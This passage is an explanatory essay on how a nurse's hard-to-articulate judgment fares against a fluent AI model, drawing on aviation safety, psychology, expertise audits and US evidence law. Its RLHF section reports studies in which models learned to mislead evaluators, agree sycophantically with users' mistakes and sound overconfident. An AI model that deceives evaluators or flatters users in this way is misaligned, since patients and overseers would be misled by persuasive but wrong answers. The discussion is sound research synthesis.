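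New laws could strengthen this pressure to agree. In November 2026, the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, called for legislation to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients, as Bettelheim and Owens (2026) reported in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*. Such a shield would be fair to physicians who reasonably followed bad advice. But if it didn't also protect those who reasonably overruled the AI, following the AI would become legally safer even when a physician had good reason to disagree.

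### Who gets heard

Patients may also think less of a doctor whom an AI contradicts. *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty* (Shannon, 2026) reports that people who had a stress-management session with a doctor simulated by a language model perceived more laziness and uncertainty when an AI disagreed with the doctor. This experiment is weak evidence about real doctors, whose patients may have known them for years and can see how carefully they work.

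*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomized study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They also adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they thought the advice came from. This is good news if it means that physicians judge advice by its content. But it doesn't show that they can tell good advice from bad, since they could adopt both equally often, whatever they believe the source to be.

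The study compared AI with specialists, and a nurse doesn't have a specialist's status. When she calls the doctor, he may have the model's assessment and its four reasons in front of him, but only her word that something is wrong. Sociologists have long found that members of a group form expectations about one another's competence from rank, occupation and other signs of status. People with higher status speak more, and others accept more of what they say, even when their rank is irrelevant to the question.

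In 1954, the psychologist E. Paul Torrance gave problems to US bomber crews, each consisting of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. Some of the problems had nothing to do with flying. Crews were more likely to adopt a right answer if the pilot had thought of it than if the gunner had, because an answer counted for less when it came from the gunner.

This can be dangerous, as airlines learned in December 1978, when a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The other two cockpit crew members mentioned the fuel, but they either didn't grasp how urgent the situation was or didn't make that clear to him. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. US accident investigators recommended that airlines train captains to involve their crews in decisions and other crew members to be more assertive.

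This approach became known as crew resource management. Junior crew members practice raising a concern in steps, starting with a question or an observation and becoming more direct if the captain doesn't respond. Captains practice asking for objections and responding to them. Evaluations generally find that crews like the training and behave differently in simulators afterward, but airline accidents are too rare to show clearly how many the training has prevented.

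Hospitals have adapted the method. In one widely taught script, a staff member says "I'm concerned", then "I'm uncomfortable", then "This is a safety issue". The script suits a nurse who can't explain her impression, because none of these statements requires an argument. Under the related "two-challenge rule", a staff member who gets no adequate response raises the concern again, and takes it to someone more senior if that fails too.

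Both people in a disagreement can take the training, but a nurse who disagrees with a model can practice only her own part. If she states her concern twice, the model may give more reasons or agree with her, and neither reply requires anyone to examine the patient. In the cockpit near Portland, the crew's remarks should have led the captain to check how much fuel was left. A hospital can add a similar check by having someone examine the patient after a nurse raises a concern twice, whatever the model replies.

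## Why can a fluent argument beat knowledge that is hard to put into words?

People who can't put their knowledge into words are at a disadvantage when a decision depends on the reasons people give. Polanyi thought skilled people have this difficulty because they rely on details without attending to them. We recognize a friend by details such as the shape of the nose and the set of the eyes, but we attend to the whole face. A pianist who starts attending to her fingers may stumble. Polanyi also worked out a rule that cyclists follow to stay upright. When the bicycle tips, they steer into the fall along a curve, and the faster they are riding, the gentler the curve. Hardly any cyclist could state this rule, and learning it wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

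How much of their knowledge people can put into words also depends on how others ask. Polanyi noted that a witness who can't describe a face may still be able to assemble it from police pictures of noses, mouths and eyes. In 1993, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter published a study of nurses in neonatal intensive care, who could often tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. When the researchers took them through particular cases in detail, the nurses named many cues, including some that had not appeared in the medical literature. A nurse who disagrees with a model during a shift has no interviewer to draw out these cues, unless someone has designed the model to do so.

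### Skill or mere confidence

A hunch that nobody can explain may also be worthless. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment, and Klein for studying the successes of firefighters and other experts. They had expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting professional intuition. The environment must be regular enough that what a person notices predicts what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those regularities through practice with feedback. Her confidence is not a reliable guide to whether she is right.

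Picking stocks fails the first condition because prices offer few stable cues, however long someone studies them. The second condition fails in the psychologist Robin Hogarth's story of an early twentieth-century physician who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch and went from bed to bed without washing his hands, so he was probably infecting them. He had plenty of practice, but the feedback was misleading because each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

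The nurse's work meets both conditions fairly well. Patients who deteriorate after surgery often show early signs, and she usually finds out within a day or two how they fared. But treatment can hide what would have happened without it, and her experience covers only the complications she has seen many times. Twenty years on surgical wards may have taught her a lot about internal bleeding and almost nothing about a rare drug reaction, yet she might say "he doesn't look right" with equal confidence in either case.

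### Does giving reasons spoil a good judgment?

If the hospital requires the nurse to justify her impression, trying to do so may change it. Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber, while others did an unrelated task. Those who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup. The researchers called this "verbal overshadowing".

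Later studies suggested that the effect was smaller, so more than 30 laboratories repeated the experiment for *Registered Replication Report* (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014). When people described the robber right after the video and saw the lineup 20 minutes later, they were 4 percentage points less likely to pick him than people who hadn't described him. When they waited 20 minutes and described him just before the lineup, they were 16 percentage points less likely. In the second version, people described an older memory and had a shorter gap before the lineup, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these mattered. Laura Mickes and John Wixted pointed out in 2015 that the robber was in every lineup, so describing him may have left people's memory of his face intact and only made them more reluctant to pick anyone.

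Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked for *Consumer Reports*. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the tasters, with an average correlation of 0.55. Among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was only 0.11. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people pick reasons that are easy to state, such as a jam's chunkiness, and then adjust their ratings to match. However, these ratings are preferences, so a student who disagrees with an expert hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

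Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine (1999) asked self-described basketball experts to predict tournament games, and those who analyzed their reasons picked fewer winners than those who didn't. But training may offer some protection. In a 1996 experiment by Joseph Melcher and Schooler, describing a wine made regular drinkers without training worse at recognizing it later, but it didn't impair trained tasters, who have a vocabulary for what they taste.

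Giving reasons can therefore make a sound judgment worse, especially when a person lacks good words for what she perceives. None of these experiments involved clinicians or an opponent, so we don't know how much the nurse's judgment would worsen if she had to argue with a model. She could reduce the risk by recording how worried she is before anyone asks her why.

### What listeners mistake for knowledge

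People choosing between the nurse's answer and the model's can't see what either answer is based on, so they may go by how easy each one is to follow. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) showed people simple statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", in colors that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were slightly more likely to judge the easy-to-read statements true. Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that it made false statements seem truer even to people who knew the correct answer.

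Confidence has a similar effect. Paul Price and Eric Stone (2004) had people compare two fictitious financial advisors who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. The advisors were equally good at telling which stocks were more likely to rise, but one gave more extreme probabilities than his record justified. People tended to prefer him and to think he knew more, which Price and Stone called the "confidence heuristic". Listeners can correct for this when they catch an error, but not when they can't check the answer. In a 2007 study by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, a confident witness lost more credibility than a hesitant one after a mistake was revealed.

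These shortcuts are often sensible with human speakers, since someone who knows a subject can usually explain it more smoothly and has more reason to sound sure. They work less well with a fluent model, whose confidence can also mislead. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models are on average more confident than accurate. They were most overconfident on hard tasks, where a listener is least able to check them, and underconfident on the easiest.

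Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the model's standard explanations, people generally overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations raised their confidence further without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's internal confidence was a better guide to its accuracy than the impression people got from its prose, so the explanations left out information that would have helped people judge the answers.

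### How training on approval can reward persuasion

Models may also learn to take advantage of these shortcuts, without anyone intending it. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further on human preferences, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its standard form, it has four steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same question.
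2. A person, the rater, chooses the better answer, often within minutes.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices. It gives each answer a score, and a larger gap between two scores means a higher predicted chance that raters will prefer the higher-scoring one.
4. Developers adjust the first model to produce high-scoring answers more often, while limiting how far it moves from its original behavior.

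The scores reflect truth only as far as raters can recognize and reward it. When raters can't check an answer, the reward model learns what they like about it instead. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to an accurate one that expresses doubt, so models learn to sound sure. Tests can have the same effect without raters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that most tests mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for expressing uncertainty. A model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly then earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know."

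A small preference among raters can have a large effect. Suppose a model answers a question correctly but hesitantly 60% of the time, and wrongly but confidently 40% of the time. Raters can't check the answer, and in 70% of comparisons they choose the confident one. In the idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of the confident answer as follows:

new odds = old odds × (0.7/0.3)^β,

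where β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores. With β = 1, the share of wrong answers rises from 40% to 61%. With β = 2, it rises to 78%, although the raters' preference hasn't changed.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes this mechanism when the convincing answer is one that agrees with the user's mistake. Training makes agreement more common if agreeing answers are overrepresented among high-scoring answers, but it cannot amplify agreement if the model never produces such answers in the first place.

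The strength of raters' preferences also matters. Suppose an answer that agrees with a mistake beats nine out of ten corrections 60% of the time, but loses to the tenth, an unusually clear one, 99% of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet corrections have the higher average score because the clear one scores so well. Gentle training would then make the model agree with the mistake less often. A minority of raters who know the subject can therefore have a large influence if they strongly favor good corrections.

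Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a language model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Training on these scores can therefore also make a model more truthful where the scores favor the truth.

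### A disputed experiment

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF would lead models to mislead real people. They trained two small models, now very old, one to answer questions about long texts and the other to write programs. For the question-answering model, they tried both a general reward model and one trained specifically on judgments of such answers. Thirty-five paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer with the text in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge and test each program.

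| Task and source of reward | Rise in evaluators' approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. Some of the trained model's wrong answers included invented statistics or consistent arguments that contained a subtle fallacy. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's programs even though they spent slightly longer on them, so the mistakes weren't due to carelessness.

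In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind this result, which had looked like strong evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The training software had cut the texts so short that in almost nine out of ten cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models didn't receive the texts at all, so they could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. When the researchers reran the original training, their model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The software had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

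They then repeated the training for one of the three setups with a newer model, the full texts and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the texts again, the model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, since human raters often can't check everything either.

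The original figures are therefore poor evidence of how much a well-run training process would mislead people. Still, the two sets of results are consistent. Training made answers more accurate when the model and the reward model had the facts, but when neither had them, the model could earn more reward only by arguing better. Developers can now check answers automatically when they train models on mathematics and code, which makes this problem less likely. No such check exists for an impression that a nurse can't describe, and a rater who sees only the chart lacks what she saw at the bedside.

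### More claims, less accuracy

Developers can also deliberately train a model to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 people in the UK who each discussed political issues with one of 19 models. In some conversations, a reward model trained on 56,283 earlier ones picked each reply from at least 12 candidates, choosing the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. This moved opinion by an extra 2.3 percentage points on average with the open-weight models. A small model that anyone could run on a laptop became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from 2024.

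The researchers also tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Across all the conditions, the number of checkable claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. This fits the later contests in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert persuaders.

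Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the share tended to fall when persuasiveness rose. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered accuracy by about 2 points in the open-weight models, while training them to imitate successful conversations raised it by about 5 points and left persuasiveness unchanged.

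The false claims were probably a by-product of making more claims, rather than what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive. This is weak evidence by itself, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, false claims also weren't associated with greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

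The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training produced about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average was fewer than six claims, 16% of them inaccurate. This is roughly 6.6 false claims per conversation instead of 0.9. A person who knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can't say why, would have to find the false claims among 15 or so accurate ones. These were political conversations, and a model that isn't trying to persuade may behave differently.

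### Testing for knowledge the model lacks

The nurse can show that she has knowledge without explaining it. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test that uses only a person's past judgments and what happened afterward. It checks whether those judgments still predict the outcome among cases that are identical in everything the algorithm has to go on. If the nurse uses nothing beyond the chart, then among patients with identical charts, her worry should be unrelated to who gets worse.

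Suppose the hospital finds 40 pairs of past patients whose charts match. For each pair, it swaps the nurse's judgments of the two patients and checks whether she would have made more or fewer errors.

| What happened in the pair | Number of pairs | Effect of swapping her judgments |
|---|---|---|
| She judged both patients the same way | 22 | None |
| She judged them differently, but both had the same outcome | 8 | None |
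| She worried only about the one who deteriorated | 9 | Two more errors |
| She worried only about the one who stayed stable | 1 | Two fewer errors |

Only the last ten pairs are informative. If the nurse knew nothing beyond the charts, she would be as likely to pick the wrong patient as the right one in each pair, and her chance of getting at least nine out of ten right would be 11/1,024, or about 1%. A result that good would therefore give the hospital good evidence that she notices something the chart doesn't contain.

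Alur and colleagues applied the test to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score based on nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse, was arguably better at this than the doctors. They admitted 99% of the patients who turned out to need hospital care and sent home 24% of those who didn't. Admitting only patients who scored above 1 would have changed those figures to 98% and 33%. Yet among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs to the score, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have increased errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in only two. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine facts, the chance of a result this lopsided would be less than one in ten billion, so they had something to add even though they were arguably less accurate overall.

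Such knowledge can sometimes be put into words. For example, the score leaves out whether a patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can easily find out and write down. To separate tacit knowledge from information the model simply lacks, a hospital could add everything the nurse can state to the model's input and repeat the test. Her judgments can also change the outcomes used to test them. If her worry leads to treatment that keeps a patient stable, it will look like a false alarm in the records, which hides her skill. The records could also overstate her skill if doctors intervene simply because she was worried.

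Two patients' detailed charts rarely match exactly. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) compared patients on just nine facts, and 2,893 of them still fell into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. They therefore grouped patients who "look the same" to a whole family of algorithms, meaning that none of those algorithms could predict much about who within the group would do badly. This reduced thousands of possible combinations to seven groups, and the doctors' decisions still added information.

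Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, proved how much a person's judgments can improve predictions within such a group. Suppose half the patients in a group deteriorate, so the model can do no better than give each a 50% risk. The nurse worries about half of them, and her judgment is correct for 80% of the group. If the hospital predicts an 80% risk for those she worries about and 20% for the others, the average squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.16. The theorem guarantees that the error falls by at least four times the squared covariance between her judgments and the outcomes, apart from a small approximation error. The covariance here is 0.15, which gives 4 × 0.15², or 0.09, the same as the drop from 0.25 to 0.16. In a test on chest X-rays, radiologists were less accurate than the algorithms on average, but their judgments improved predictions for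 nearly 30% of patients.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, proved that consulting a person has no value for a decision, even if she improves the prediction, unless something she might say would change the best action. They compared what five radiologists added to an algorithm's readings of chest X-rays for five conditions. When false alarms and misses were treated as equally bad, radiologists' readings that improved the prediction more tended to have more estimated value for the decision. When false alarms were treated as five times as bad as misses, that estimated value fell to zero in 18 of the 25 radiologist-condition pairs, though the radiologists' knowledge was the same.

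On the ward, as before, someone should wake the doctor whenever the risk exceeds about 5%. Suppose that, among patients with the same model estimate, the nurse worries about 60% of those who will deteriorate and 10% of those who won't. If the model estimates a patient's risk at 3%, her worry raises it to 16%, and she should wake the doctor. If the model estimates 30% and she isn't worried, the risk falls to 16%, and she should still wake the doctor. Her judgment can change the decision only when the model's estimate is between about 0.8% and 10%. A hospital that is short of experienced nurses would gain most by sending them to patients in that range, including many whom the model rates as stable.

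## How do courts deal with experts who persuade better than they know?

Jurors often hear two experts contradict each other on a question that none of them could answer alone. The patient's daughter is in much the same position if she learns that the nurse is worried and that the model rates her father stable. She has no medical training, and one side argues far better than the other.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice can have good grounds for trusting one expert over another while remaining a novice. A physicist can judge a colleague partly by comparing the colleague's answers with her own. A novice has no answers of her own, or too little confidence in them to use them this way. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that she might use instead:

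1. the arguments each expert gives for one view and against the other
2. agreement from other experts
3. other experts' assessments of the two, including formal credentials
4. signs of interests or biases
5. each expert's track record.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, agrees that a novice is unlikely to settle the question herself, but argues against trying to solve the problem at all. That may suit people who can suspend judgment, but a jury has to return a verdict, and someone on the ward has to decide whether to wake the doctor.

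### Why winning an argument is only an indirect sign

Much of an expert's argument consists of statements that only specialists can check. A novice usually can't tell whether they are true or how strongly they support the conclusion, but she can see whether each expert answers the other's points. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, Goldman thinks she may reasonably infer that the first knows more and is therefore more likely to be right.

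An expert may argue well without knowing more, and one who does know more may still be wrong about the case. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who considers an expert's demeanor especially untrustworthy where people pay well for it, as they do in adversarial trials.

The first step is even weaker with an AI model, because a model can answer almost any objection within seconds, whichever side it is arguing.

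### Do several models count as several witnesses?

Goldman's example of worthless agreement is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds nothing to his word. Nor does the agreement of someone who follows him only 80% of the time, if that person is just as likely to follow him when he is wrong. After hearing a first expert, the novice should multiply her odds that this expert is right by

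P(second agrees | first is right) / P(second agrees | first is wrong).

Suppose the nurse was 70% sure the man was deteriorating, and her confidence fell to 21% when a model that is 90% accurate rated him stable. The hospital then asks a second model, which also rates him stable.

| Second model | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Nurse's confidence afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
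| Copies the first | 100% | 100% | 21% |
| Shares many of its errors | 95% | 60% | 14% |
| Makes independent errors | 90% | 10% | 3% |

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that, on one leaderboard, when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A model that sees another's answer may also adopt it, as some did in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment.

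A second expert's agreement is worth more when she could have caught the first expert's mistake. Goldman notes that she may even start from the first expert's reasons, provided she looks for objections the first never considered. A second model that receives new bedside observations is therefore more useful than one that rereads the same chart.

### A model's credentials, interests and record

Credentials summarize what other experts think of someone's competence. A person with a medical license has passed an examination and spent years treating patients under supervision. A model can pass the same examination without that training, so its score is weaker evidence of how it will perform on a ward.

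Goldman illustrates how interests can affect conclusions with a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Unfavorable conclusions appeared in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies might choose to study their more promising drugs.

A model earns no fee, but its developer, the business that deploys it and the person who writes the prompt all have interests. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a Texas lawsuit over a factory explosion in which the plaintiffs said an expert for the manufacturer 3M had used ChatGPT to create more than 80% of his report. In one prompt, he asked it to show how 3M was "0% at fault". The prompt shows that the conclusion came before the analysis, which the report alone might not reveal.

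The other side can also test a model in a way that no court can test a human witness, by giving the same model the opposite instruction. If it makes an equally good case that 3M was entirely at fault, then the quality of its argument is not evidence of who caused the explosion.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because a claim that only specialists can assess today may be easy to check later. In 2000, few people could work out whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. A novice can therefore verify an expert's predictions without understanding the method. Jurors rarely get the chance, because they can't collect the testifying experts' records themselves.

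A record is much easier to compile for a model. A hospital can run the model on thousands of past cases, as long as it didn't learn their outcomes during training. The record applies only to that version of the model with those instructions, and the past cases should again resemble the one at hand.

### What sways jurors

Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel (1996) showed mock jurors a videotaped trial in which a worker blamed his illness on chemicals at his workplace. They varied the credentials of the worker's scientific expert and how technical the testimony was. Better credentials made the expert more persuasive only when the testimony was hard to follow. Jurors seem to rely on an expert's credentials when they can't assess the testimony itself.

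Sanja Kutnjak Ivković and Valerie Hans (2003) interviewed former civil jurors and found that they considered how clearly experts explained things, as well as their credentials and motives. Clear explanations can help jurors notice a bad argument, but a good delivery can also hide one. In a 1973 demonstration, Donald Naftulin and colleagues hired an actor to lecture professionals under the name "Dr. Fox". The lecture was full of contradictions and invented words, but the audience rated him favorably. The researchers didn't compare him with a competent lecturer, so the demonstration can't show how much his delivery contributed to the ratings.

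Robert Cramer, Stanley Brodsky and Jamie DeCoster (2009) had an expert testify with low, medium or high confidence, and mock jurors found the expert most credible at medium confidence. This suggests that jurors penalize experts who seem too sure of themselves. That tendency offers little protection against a model, which can use a moderate tone whether or not it is right.

Jurors have trouble detecting some serious flaws in research. Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and Gabriel Nunez (2009) asked people who had reported for jury duty to read about an expert's study. Depending on the version, the study was sound, lacked a control group, had a confounding factor or allowed the experimenter's expectations to influence the results. The jurors thought less of the study when it lacked a control group, but generally missed the other two flaws.

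These experiments show what makes experts credible to jurors, but they don't show how often juries reach the right verdict. Real jurors also deliberate together and hear much more evidence. Still, the results help explain why courts don't leave jurors to assess experts on their own.

### Testing the method before the jury hears it

US judges can exclude an expert before they testify to the jury. From 1923, under *Frye v. United States*, federal courts asked whether the expert's method had gained general acceptance in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to also consider whether anyone had tested the method, whether it had been peer reviewed and how often it produced errors. Goldman points out that general acceptance and peer review still depend on the opinions of other experts.

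Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now sets out the conditions. The side that offers an expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony:

- will help the jury or judge
- rests on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

Researchers at RAND found that judges excluded more expert evidence in federal civil cases in the years after *Daubert*, though that doesn't show they excluded the right evidence. When Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed state judges in 2001, most supported judges acting as gatekeepers, but few could show they understood scientific concepts such as error rates. In a study by Kovera and McAuliff (2000), flaws in an expert's research had little effect on whether judges said they would admit it.

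Screening is nevertheless the courtroom procedure that transfers best to AI models, because it doesn't require anyone to argue with them. A hospital can count a model's errors on cases with known outcomes before anyone on the ward reads its reasons. This is simpler than assessing an expert's research methods, which judges without scientific training may struggle to do. The hospital still has to choose the right cases and repeat the test when the model changes.

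### Cross-examination and its limits

Once a judge admits an expert, the opposing lawyer can question that expert before the jury. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court described vigorous cross-examination as a proper way to attack weak but admissible evidence. Experiments have found mixed evidence that it works. Austin and Kovera (2015) found that questions informed by science could help mock jurors recognize that a study lacked a control group, but an earlier experiment by Kovera's group had found little benefit.

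Cross-examination works partly because people who are bluffing tend to run out of good answers. Suppose a witness who knows the subject answers 90% of hard questions smoothly, and one who doesn't answers 60% smoothly. Each smooth answer multiplies the odds that the witness knows the subject by 1.5, and ten in a row multiply them by about 58 if the questions are independent. But if a model answers smoothly 99% of the time when it is right and 98% when it is wrong, ten smooth answers multiply the odds that it is right by only about 1.1.

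A model's concession is also less informative than a human expert's. When a human expert admits a mistake under hostile questioning, jurors can reasonably take it seriously, because the admission damages the expert's side and reputation. Models in Kim and Khashabi's experiment often gave up a right answer when a user merely asserted a different one. A cross-examiner could therefore make an accurate model look unreliable.

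Some parts of cross-examination still work. A questioner can check whether the model's sources exist, look for invented facts, or compare its answers to the same question in separate sessions. These checks use outside information or compare conversations, so the model can't pass them just by replying well. They are less useful when the model consistently makes the same error from accurate facts, as it might when the chart is missing something the nurse has noticed.

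### Opposing, neutral and joint experts

The other side can also call its own expert. Lora Levett and Kovera (2008) tested whether an opposing expert who criticized a flawed study would help mock jurors tell it from a sound one. The criticism made jurors more skeptical of the first expert whether the study was sound or not. In a dispute with a model, a similar effect would lower the switch rate whether the model is right or wrong, without necessarily improving the truth advantage. Debate between two models has to avoid this problem to work.

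Under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, a judge may instead appoint a neutral expert. Judges seldom do this, but in the 1990s a federal judge overseeing thousands of lawsuits about silicone breast implants appointed a panel of four scientists, who found no good evidence that the implants caused diseases of the immune system or connective tissue. In an experiment by Cooper and Joan Hall (2000), mock jurors tended to side with a court-appointed expert, which is harmful if that expert is wrong.

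A neutral expert has no incentive to please one side but can still be wrong. A hospital could ask a physician with no stake in the model to examine the man. This would help the nurse more than a neutral review of the chart, because the physician might notice what she noticed.

Australian courts developed another procedure, concurrent evidence, in which experts testify together. They usually meet beforehand and write a joint statement of where they agree, where they disagree and why. At the hearing, the judge leads a discussion in which the experts can question each other. Judges and experts who have used it often say that it clarifies the dispute and saves time, and a pilot scheme in Manchester, England, received favorable reviews. But participants' satisfaction doesn't show that the procedure makes decisions more accurate, and the legal scholar Gary Edmond has questioned how well it deals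 with unreliable expert evidence. A live discussion could also favor the more assertive expert.

In a dispute with a model, the joint statement would be more useful than the discussion. If the nurse and the model both list the observations behind their answers, the daughter or a doctor can see that they agree about the patient's blood pressure and that only the nurse has seen him. In a live discussion, the model could overwhelm the nurse with more reasons or drop its answer just because she disagreed, and either would obscure the fact that only she has seen him.

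### Proposed Rule 707

If a human expert relies on an AI system, US courts can assess the system's reliability under Rule 702. The rule may not apply when a witness with no relevant expertise presents the system's output. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of someone who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system without knowing how it works. Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which proposed Rule 707 to close this gap.

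The original proposal covered machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. Evidence that would fall under Rule 702 if it came from a human would have to meet the same four requirements. The proposal exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer, mentions the committee's example of a malpractice case in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a physician missed a diagnosis. Without such a rule, a party might be able to put that report before a jury without anyone who could explain how reliable it was.

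The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to seek comments, with the Justice Department dissenting. The committee received more than 70 written comments, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Commenters disagreed even about whether the problem exists. Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs. The American Bar Association called the proposal redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

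Other critics objected to the rule's effects. The American Association for Justice argued that it could impose stricter standards on evidence that courts routinely admit, such as location data and surveillance footage. Some commentators worried that only wealthy parties could afford the experts needed to analyze complex systems. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argued that the wording would let in more unreliable testimony. There were also concerns that the rule would make it easier to offer AI evidence without a human expert. The legal scholar Andrea Roth wrote in reply that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

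Roth's reply is partly persuasive, since a reliability test is stricter than no test. But the original text didn't say whether a party could meet that test without calling an expert. The committee's revised draft of May 2026 ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and allows other proof only in exceptional circumstances. It also covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence, and requires parties to give notice before using AI evidence.

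The draft's explanatory note asks judges to consider, among other things:

- whether the training data represent the people involved in the case
- whether tests of the system resembled the case at hand
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have assessed it
- what records it keeps, and whether others can reproduce its output.

The note acknowledges that lawyers can't cross-examine an AI system, and that this remains a concern even after a judge admits its output. The opposing side could still present contrary data, call an expert or point out the system's inconsistencies. The note also suggests that judges should tell jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Nothing in the studies of jurors suggests that such a warning alone would help them tell right outputs from wrong ones.

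The proposal is not in force, and the committee didn't release the revised draft for comment. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium to consider whether it needed the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

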